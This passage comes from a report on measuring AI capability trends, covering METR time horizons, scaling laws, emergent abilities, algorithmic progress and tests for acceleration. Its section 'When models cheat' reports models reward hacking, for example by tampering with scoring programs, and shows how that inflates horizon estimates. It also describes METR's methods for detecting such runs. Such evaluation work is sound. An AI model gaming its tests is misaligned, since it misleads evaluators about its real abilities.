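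Extending the curve to 99% success gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about seven seconds. This estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### The doubling time and its revisions

A doubling time of $d$ days means that the horizon grows by a factor of $2^{365/d}$ each year. Modest differences in $d$ become large differences in annual growth:

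| Models and tasks | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4× |
| Original tasks, models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Original tasks, models since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| Original tasks, models since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

The last five rows come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. For models since 2023, the interval around the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which means the time horizon multiplies by 4.8 to 11 each year. METR lists no intervals in its comparison for the two rates since 2024, which are based on fewer models and a shorter period.

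The individual horizons moved more than the long-run trend did:

| Model | Original tasks, minutes | Time Horizon 1.1, minutes | 95% interval for 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation (the penalty on extreme values). The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, according to a research note by METR (2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and the horizons of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are about six and a half doublings apart. If the correction had lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left GPT-4's unchanged, the doubling time between them would have risen by about 5%.

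### Too few long tasks

In February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it estimated "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Finding the point where a model succeeds half the time requires tasks on which it fails about half the time. Without them, the fit has to extrapolate from shorter tasks, and the result depends heavily on the slope. Suppose a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks:

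| Slope | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 7.9 hours | 9.9 hours | 13.7 hours | 22.1 hours |

All four curves match for two-hour tasks, so only longer tasks can show which one is right. METR gives the regularisation mistake as an example of how results depend more on analysis choices as the best models complete more of the tasks.

Because there are so few long tasks, the result on each one also has a large effect on the estimated horizon. If only five tasks determined the horizon, completing three instead of two would raise the log-odds of success by 0.81. With a slope of 0.4 per doubling of task length, that would double the horizon about twice, from 16 hours to more than 60. The actual fit also uses shorter tasks, so the effect is smaller.

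Adding more long tasks helps narrow the uncertainty. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and used estimates for the others, and in a February 2026 progress report it already described the expanded set as "nearly saturated" (METR, 2026).

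Thin coverage had been a problem before. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discusses, many of them in cybersecurity or machine learning. Developers train models in these skills for commercial reasons, so horizons could rise faster than ability at other software work even if no company cares about the chart. This is a fair concern about how far the results generalise, but it is not evidence that the measured gains are false.

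### When models cheat

Models sometimes pass a task in a way its designers did not intend, for example by tampering with the scoring program. This is called reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

The way METR scores cheating makes little difference for most models in the series, but it greatly changes the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. In June 2026, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the cheating, and it did not consider these estimates robust. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about 20 months of progress.

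An invented example shows how scoring alone can produce such a large range. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in three of every ten runs on long tasks, fails in three and cheats in four.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate | Log-odds | Horizon relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 30% | −0.85 | 1× |
| Leave out | 50% | 0 | 4.3× |
| Count as success | 70% | 0.85 | 19× |

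The last column assumes a slope of 0.4. A steeper slope would shrink the differences.

None of these treatments shows what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that might have solved the task if it had not found a shortcut. Leaving the runs out is accurate only if the model would have done as well on them as on its other runs, but it may cheat mainly when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success measures something other than the intended skill. The lowest figure best represents what the model demonstrably did under the rules. Someone assessing risk should also look at the range of figures and at the cheating itself.

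### Whose working time

Critics object that the scale is based on a small, selected group of people. METR typically has about four attempts per task, according to Nguyen and Fithian, and most of its testers attended highly ranked universities. The share of tasks that rely on an expert's estimate because they lack a usable measured time has also grown, from about 12% in the original paper to 29% in Time Horizon 1.1.

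An error that multiplies all task times by the same factor does not change the doubling time. If every recorded time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and the line would keep its slope. But the date at which models reach a given horizon would shift by 3.3 doublings, or about 23 months at the original pace.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human task times affect the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's task lengths include only people who succeeded, so accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

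The analysis is a forum post, and AI wrote nearly all its code, but the code is public. The analysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. If they had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for shorter tasks, and the trend would understate growth.

Familiarity with a project makes a larger difference. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some of METR's own software problems, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. If the same ratios held for METR's other tasks, Opus 4.5's 289 minutes might be 16 to 58 minutes of a maintainer's time.

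The choice of people can also affect the measured pace of progress. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, using estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for 2024 models. They suggest that the estimates may be too low, especially for the easier problems, which would widen the range of task lengths at the low end and make progress look faster.

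### Tidy tasks, mostly software

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, while most jobs involve other people, missing information and goals that no program can check. METR agrees with this criticism and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs.

To test how much messiness matters, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of it, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. However, they improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This supports using the chart to study the pace of progress, but the support is limited because even the messier tasks were scored automatically. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the quality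 of the whole result.

The gap may be larger in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that 80% horizons on real research tasks are minutes, not hours.

The horizons also apply mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has studied other domains and found similar exponential trends, though the horizons differ in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A statement such as "AI can do five-hour tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of task.

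### The 50% bar

One argument in the debate around cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's essay *Misplaced panic over AI progress* is that the value of a 50% success rate depends on the user. A researcher who checks every result can keep the good ones, but a company that sends results straight to customers may need a success rate between 95% and 99.9%. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95% success, compared with nearly five hours at 50%.

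METR replies that the choice of success threshold has little effect on the trend. In the original paper, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. A 50% horizon is also easier to estimate, since high success rates leave few failures to learn from. The human professionals completed only about half their attempts on the two longer collections of tasks, which makes their performance another useful comparison.

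The reply addresses the pace of progress, but not whether a model is ready for a particular job. The 50% and 80% horizons follow matching trends, and METR expects a 99% horizon to do the same but has too little data to check. The 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% horizon for deciding whether to use a model without supervision, but an 80% success rate is still too low for many uses.

### Whether each doubling is an equal gain

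Each doubling of the horizon is not necessarily an equal gain in ability, even though minutes and hours are real units. METR fits its curve by assuming that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models by estimating from the data how difficulty changes with human time.

Difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length over most of the range but was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. A ten-minute task is apparently not much harder for a model than a three-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The fitted curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's curves did, which is good evidence that the flat region is not just an artifact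 of the fit.

This may explain why the interval for GPT-4 is relatively wide even though METR has plenty of short tasks. If difficulty hardly changes over a range of task lengths, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. Part of the rapid growth since 2024 could also come from models crossing this flat region. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of only about five minutes on the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizons have grown exponentially, but their results mean that a doubling in 2024 and a doubling in 2026 may represent different amounts of improvement.

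### Longer and more open-ended tasks

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, examines public models' abilities that could speed up AI research and development. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

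In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

These tasks address the criticism that METR tests only what a program can score, but they give up some of the original method's advantages. Expert judgments cost more than automatic checks, and experts can disagree. Very long tasks are also expensive to time, so the top of the scale depends more on estimates of how long people would take. If every design fails a test, the results can show that models fall short of a standard but not by how much, so they can't be used to estimate a 50% horizon.

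## Relating capability to training compute and model size

Plotting capability against training compute or model size, instead of release date, helps estimate how much models improve with scale. This is useful to developers because they must choose the size of a training run before they know what the model will be able to do.

### Scaling laws for prediction loss

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Prediction loss measures how badly it does this. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained over 400 models and then used the results to design a larger one, Chinchilla:

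$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As before, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other two terms are the loss added by having finite parameters and finite data.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart and refitted the formula, obtaining $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The table applies these values to models with 20 training tokens per parameter. The last column, $e^{-L}$, is the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives to the correct next token.

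| Parameters | Tokens | Compute, FLOP | Predicted loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.63 | 7.2% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 2.17 | 11.4% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.97 | 13.9% |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.89 | 15.2% |

Each row uses 100 times as much compute as the one above, and each step lowers the loss by less than half as much as the previous step. The third row is Chinchilla. The original runs used models of up to about 16 billion parameters, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

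Loss depends on how a developer divides compute between parameters and data, as well as on the total compute. If a developer spends Chinchilla's compute on a model with a tenth of the parameters and ten times the data, the formula predicts a loss of 2.03. A run with a better balance could reach the same loss with about a sixth of the compute. Developers may still prefer the small model because it is cheaper to run. Such a model will look surprisingly good on a plot of ability against size, but surprisingly weak on a plot of ability against compute.

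The refit also showed that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting software had stopped too early and that their paper had rounded the exponents enough to make its predictions inaccurate. Their published formula implied that the best use of compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla with 20. The corrected formula gives about 20 and agrees with their two other methods.

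That result has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) compared three versions of the underlying model sizes, which differ by up to 15.2%, and found that the choice did not meaningfully change the fitted law or the best ratio. However, the law assumes that a model sees each token only once, which is often untrue now. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) replaces $D$ with an effective amount of data that depends on how many tokens are unique and how often they repeat.

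### Why a smooth loss curve does not settle a skill

Loss is an average over every token, and a particular skill may affect very few tokens. A model could therefore become much better at arithmetic with hardly any change in its average loss. The loss on the tokens that matter for a skill may also fall at a different rate from the average.

The relationship between loss and test performance also depends on the text used to measure the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compares models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama. It relates the same models' test scores to loss measured on different texts. When loss is measured on C4, both groups follow the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When it is measured on program code, the C4 models appear to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions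 in conversation, the same switch reverses which collection looks better.

### Families of models trained alike

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of scale is to train a family of models that differ in size and little else. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia* with eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained every model on about 300 billion tokens in the same order. The team trained each size twice, once on a standard collection of English text and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed, and saved 154 intermediate versions of each of the 16 models.

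This design allows experiments that commercial releases do not. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% or 21% of some training runs with mostly feminine pronouns, and a measure of gender bias fell. Nothing else had changed, so the pronouns must have caused the drop. The researchers also found that about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions about terms common in the training text, while smaller models mostly did not.

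However, the models are small, and the largest Pythia model took only about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train by the $6ND$ rule, roughly a fourteenth of GPT-3's compute. All the models were also trained on the same number of tokens, which works out to about 4,300 tokens per parameter for the smallest and only 25 for the largest. This makes the series a poor guide to how ability grows when developers divide compute efficiently between model size and training data.

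Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens. With the text, tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and architecture held fixed, models with equal loss got nearly equal scores on 12 tests, whatever their size. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Mayilvahanan and colleagues confirmed and extended this in 2025, showing that loss corresponds to capability across different architectures and even tokenizers, as long as the training text stays the same. Loss is therefore a good measure for comparing models within one laboratory but a poor one for comparing companies, which all use different data and seldom publish their losses.

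### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training anything. They assumed that all models share a few underlying capabilities and that families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect scores for 77 public models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. All are base models, meaning that they have had only pretraining.
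2. Use principal components analysis to reduce the scores to three capability factors, $S_m$. The three explain about 97% of the variation, and the first alone explains nearly 80%. The first resembles general ability, the second reasoning and the third programming.
3. Within each family $f$, relate the factors to training compute: $S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$. For the first factor, this line explained over 90% of the variation within a family.
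4. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the score on some harder task from the three factors, using models from all families together.
5. Convert each model's predicted ability into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

The last step compares models from different families by the training compute a Llama 2 model would need to match their performance. If a model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP does as well as a Llama 2 model would with $3 \times 10^{22}$, its position on this common axis is $3 \times 10^{22}$, and its family is three times as compute-efficient as Llama 2 at that level of performance.

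To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. The capability factors predicted these scores much better than compute did. When fitted only to weaker models, the method also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, which require many actions in a row. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. Fixing the formulas in advance is a much stronger safeguard than holding out data, although four months is a short test.

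The method predicts one benchmark score from others, so the model must already have been built and tested. Forecasting the scores of a model that does not exist yet requires the efficiency of its family, $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which is unknown for a new family. The 97% figure also covers only eight fairly similar tests. The earlier attempts to put coding, vision and human test-takers on the same scale gave less tidy results.

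### Direct regressions on compute

An older and simpler design skips the capability factors and fits benchmark scores to compute with an S-shaped curve:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} \approx \beta \log C + \alpha$$

Owen (2024) used public models from different families for this, as Ruan and colleagues recount. Pooling families gives the analyst many more data points, but it creates a bias if newer families are both larger and more efficient. In this invented example, both families gain 1 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute:

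| | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older family | −2 | −1 | |
| Newer family | | 0 | 1 |

A single line through all four points has a slope of 1.5. Part of that slope reflects better methods rather than more compute, so the line will overestimate what a larger model from the newer family can do. Ruan and colleagues found that compute predicted held-out scores much less accurately than their capability factors did, probably because the same amount of compute produces different levels of capability in different families.

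Direct regression is still useful for a rough overview when only compute and scores are available, but work since 2024 gives little reason to rely on it for a particular skill.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

The S-shaped curve assumes that ability rises smoothly, but some early results did not look smooth. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose sharply. GPT-3 began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP of training compute. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, rose above chance at about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

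The most striking case in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at every size when given one worked example, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed at $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP without the design change they had suggested. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted failure. If dangerous skills appeared in the same way, a developer might get no warning from its smaller models.

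Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the scoring rules. Suppose a correct answer consists of $L$ tokens, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and only a perfect answer earns credit. If the errors are independent, accuracy is about $p^L$:

| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
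| Accuracy, 5-token answer | 3.1% | 7.8% | 16.8% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy, 10-token answer | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |
| Average tokens right out of 10 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The values in the bottom row rise steadily, while those in the row above appear to jump suddenly. On a 100-question test, the first two models in that row would probably both score zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden jumps in capability depend on how performance is measured. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps disappeared. When they added more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. They then examined the jumps others had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under two of its 39 preferred metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

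This explains the arithmetic results well and probably most of the others. It does not explain all of them. Du and colleagues found that scores on MMLU and three other tests stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. For MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, they repeated the analysis with the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which changes continuously. The threshold remained. (A loss of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer, so it does not correspond to a row in the table of predicted losses.)

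*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to screen BIG-Bench for jumps can miss real ones. For example, four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the jump at the end. The survey also argues that changing the metric does not remove the jump on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and some translation.

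Luck in training could also explain sudden jumps in capability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same models repeatedly from different random starting points. On an addition task, the results fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous metric. If the share of successful runs rises gradually with model size, average ability does too, but a single run at each size can still show a jump. Frontier developers normally release only one full-scale run, so outsiders could not tell whether a jump came from scale or luck.

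*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. For tracking risks, it matters more whether a jump can be predicted, since even a smooth curve can be steep. Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on several supposedly emergent tasks from models that scored only slightly above chance, but they needed some models that had already begun to succeed. While every model is at chance, the scores contain almost no information about where the rise will start. Finer scoring can provide earlier warning, but it needs a reference answer to compare with, and an open-ended task such as breaking into a computer network has many possible solutions.

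### How often scale predicts a score

Lourie and colleagues measured how common irregular behaviour is by reclassifying 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. As the loss improved, scores on the other 28 worsened, rose and fell, varied erratically, showed no trend or jumped.

Whether a task shows a regular trend can depend on the set-up, as Lourie and colleagues found when they compared results for ten of the tasks with those from a second study. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the first study but followed a clean trend in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might therefore look regular with larger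 models or better tests, so the 61% figure does not show that those skills are inherently unpredictable. An analyst still has to show that a trend exists for the task and set-up in question before extrapolating it.

Better statistics recover some of the lost accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic scaling laws, and it worked on model families it was not trained on. But the method needs intermediate versions of the model being predicted, so it is more useful to a developer during a training run than to an outsider. *Small-Scale Experiments* similarly concludes that, across the field, well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling but do not eliminate it.

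### Separating better methods from more compute

Models improve because developers use more compute and use it more efficiently. The gain in efficiency, called algorithmic progress, is usually expressed as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. It is hard to isolate because compute and efficiency have grown together.

Ho and colleagues separate them with the capability scores from their Rosetta Stone model. They assume

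$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where $F_m$ is training compute, $k$ is the capability gained per unit of log-compute, and $b$ represents the quality of the methods. They estimate $k$ within families that share a training recipe, so that only scale varies. Then they track how fast $b$ rises among frontier models.

Take an invented pair of frontier models, one year apart. The first has a capability of 1.80 and used $10^{24}$ FLOP. The second has 2.48 and used $10^{25}$. With Ho and colleagues' average $k$ of 0.168:

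- The total gain is 0.68.
- Ten times the compute accounts for $0.168 \times \ln 10 \approx 0.39$.
- The remaining 0.29 comes from better methods, so $b$ has risen by 0.29.
- Reaching the first model's capability now takes $e^{0.29/0.168} \approx 6$ times less compute, or about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

The real data give nearly the same answer. $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a sixfold saving. The uncertainty is very large, because $k$ comes from just three Llama families with four models each:

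| Family used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Yearly saving, most capable models | Yearly saving, models with the best methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) | 8× (6–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) | 4× (3–6) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) | 30× (20–40) |

Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it, so their full range for the most capable models is 1 to 50×. The last column is for the models with the highest $b$ at each date, whether or not they were the most capable overall. Its central estimate is 9×.

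Other estimates range from about 3× a year, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues obtained in 2024 from prediction loss, to between 16× and 60×. The equation shows what it would take to produce each of them:

| Yearly saving | $k$ required if $b$ rises by 0.297 | Rise in $b$ required if $k$ is 0.168 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.270 | 0.185 |
| 6× | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| 16× | 0.107 | 0.466 |
| 60× | 0.073 | 0.688 |

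The capability of frontier models rose by only 0.55 a year in total. At a $k$ of 0.168, a 60-fold annual saving would mean better methods contributed more than the whole gain, and a 16-fold saving would leave room for compute to grow by only about 1.6× a year. The high estimates therefore cannot describe the frontier unless $k$ is much lower than the average Llama value. They are more plausible as a measure of how little compute later, smaller models need to match an old level of capability. A small model can learn from a larger one's outputs (distillation), and its own training compute then leaves out most of the compute behind its capability. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models for this reason.

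Estimates based on prediction loss should tend to be lower than those based on benchmark scores, because loss misses the improvements that developers make after pretraining. There may also be no single rate. If new methods help large models more than small ones, $k$ changes, and the saving depends on the scale at which one measures it. About 6× is a reasonable central figure for frontier models on current evidence, but the data do not rule out 3× or 20×.

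### Reinforcement learning and undisclosed compute

All of these methods work best when pretraining accounts for nearly all the compute. Reasoning models also go through extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. Because this stage doesn't train the model to predict text, loss no longer links compute to skill. Outsiders also have more difficulty estimating the compute, because it depends on the number and length of the model's attempts, whereas the $6ND$ rule uses only the size of the model and of its training text.

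Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of OpenAI's o1 is 0.51 higher than that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. At a $k$ of 0.168, pretraining compute would have to rise about 21-fold to produce the same gain. OpenAI has not published compute figures for either model, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from extra training compute, better methods or o1's longer reasoning during the test.

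Uncounted compute also inflates estimates of algorithmic progress. If reinforcement learning compute grows from almost nothing to match pretraining compute within a year, analysts who count only pretraining miss a doubling of the total. An apparent sixfold saving in compute is then really threefold, assuming a unit of compute is equally useful in both kinds of training. Ho and colleagues' 6× estimate may include some of this error, because every model that advanced their frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, while the Llama families used to estimate $k$ were not.

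Analysts usually cannot relate capability to training compute for the newest closed models, since none of the closed 2026 releases in Costa's sample has a compute value. Compute is still a good axis for open-weight families with documented training. But a line fitted to those families does little to predict the capability of a closed reasoning model, since its developer may spend much of the compute outside pretraining.

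## Fitting a trend and testing for a change of pace

Analysts plot capability against release date, fit a line and read its slope as the pace of progress. To test for a change of pace, they compute a slope ratio, the rate of progress after a chosen date divided by the rate before it. The result depends on which models they include, which curve they fit and which date they choose.

### Which models to include

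Most published trends are fitted only to models that beat every earlier release. A line through all models would describe the typical release. It could flatten if companies started releasing more small, cheap models, even if the best models kept improving at the same pace.

Fitting a trend to record-setting models also has a weakness, because some models set records by luck. In December 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash took the record among non-reasoning models in Epoch AI's frontier data with an ECI score of 135.2. It was 0.9 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the interval around its score runs from 124.3 to 136.9. Record-setters tend to be models whose scores have positive errors, and this bias is larger when more models compete. If the number of competitors grows over time, the trend will look slightly steeper than it is.

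The frontier can also speed up when no developer does. Suppose one company leads and gains 10 points a year, while a rival starts 10 points behind and gains 15. The rival takes the lead after two years, and the frontier then rises by 15 points a year instead of 10. Revenue shows the same effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Growth in the frontier companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026, largely because Anthropic's share had grown.

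### Measurement error and the choice of scale

An ordinary fit treats every score as equally reliable, which is a poor assumption near the top of METR's task suite. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the standard error for Opus 4.6 is about 1.8 times that for Claude Opus 4.5, so a fit that weights each model by the inverse square of its standard error would give Opus 4.6 about a third of the weight of Opus 4.5. Lee concluded in April 2026 that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artifact.

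Weighting helps only with independent errors. If METR's long tasks happen to suit current models, all the recent horizons will be too high, and no weighting scheme will reveal the error.

Whether progress is "exponential" also depends on the scale. Ho and colleagues found that a model's time horizon is roughly $\exp(3.69\,C - 4.58)$, where $C$ is its capability on their scale. By this formula, the frontier's steady rise of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year. The same progress is a straight line on the capability scale but curves sharply upwards when the time horizon is plotted in hours. Acceleration is therefore meaningful only relative to a stated baseline, usually a straight line on the ECI or on the logarithm of the time horizon.

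### How a slope ratio moves

This invented series has one new record every six months:

| Years since the first model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 105 | 109 | 116 | 120 | 124 | 132 | 138 | 148 | 157 |

The next table gives results for two least-squares lines, one fitted up to the breakpoint and the other from the breakpoint onwards. Both fits include the model at the breakpoint. The table gives results first for the eight oldest models and then for all ten. Rates are in points a year.

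| Breakpoint | Rate before | Rate after, eight models | Ratio | Rate after, ten models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 10.4 | 11.2 | 1.08 | 13.8 | 1.33 |
| 2 years | 10.2 | 12.4 | 1.22 | 15.0 | 1.47 |
| 2.5 years | 9.8 | 14.0 | 1.42 | 16.4 | 1.67 |

Moving the breakpoint by a year raises the ratio from 1.08 to 1.42 on the same data. Adding the two newest models then raises it to 1.67. They affect the ratio this much because they sit at the end of a short fitted line. If each had scored 3 points lower, the ratio would be 1.49 instead of 1.67.

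An analyst who tries many breakpoints and reports the most striking one will exaggerate the change, so it is better to choose the breakpoint in advance or show the ratio for a range of dates.

A ratio above 1 does not prove that anything changed at the breakpoint. A smoothly accelerating curve has a ratio above 1 wherever it is split, and a single jump can have the same effect. For example, if five models released six months apart lie on a line rising 10 points a year, and the last two are then raised by 6 points, the fitted rate becomes 13.6 points a year. That is a ratio of 1.36, although the pace is the same before and after the jump. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump adds its points only once, while a faster pace keeps adding them.

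### Epoch AI's tests for acceleration

In late 2025, Epoch AI fitted a line with one bend to the best ECI scores and placed the bend in April 2024. The rate of improvement rose by about 90%, from roughly 8 points a year to 15. In METR's time horizons, the acceleration was smaller, at 40%, and came later, in October 2024. Epoch AI linked both accelerations to the arrival of reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

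The first reasoning model, o1-preview, appeared five months after the bend in the ECI. This timing counts against the idea that reasoning models caused the bend, but does not rule it out. A fit whose two line segments must meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so it may begin to climb early to reach the higher scores that follow. With so few record-setting models, the estimated date of the bend could also easily be off by several months.

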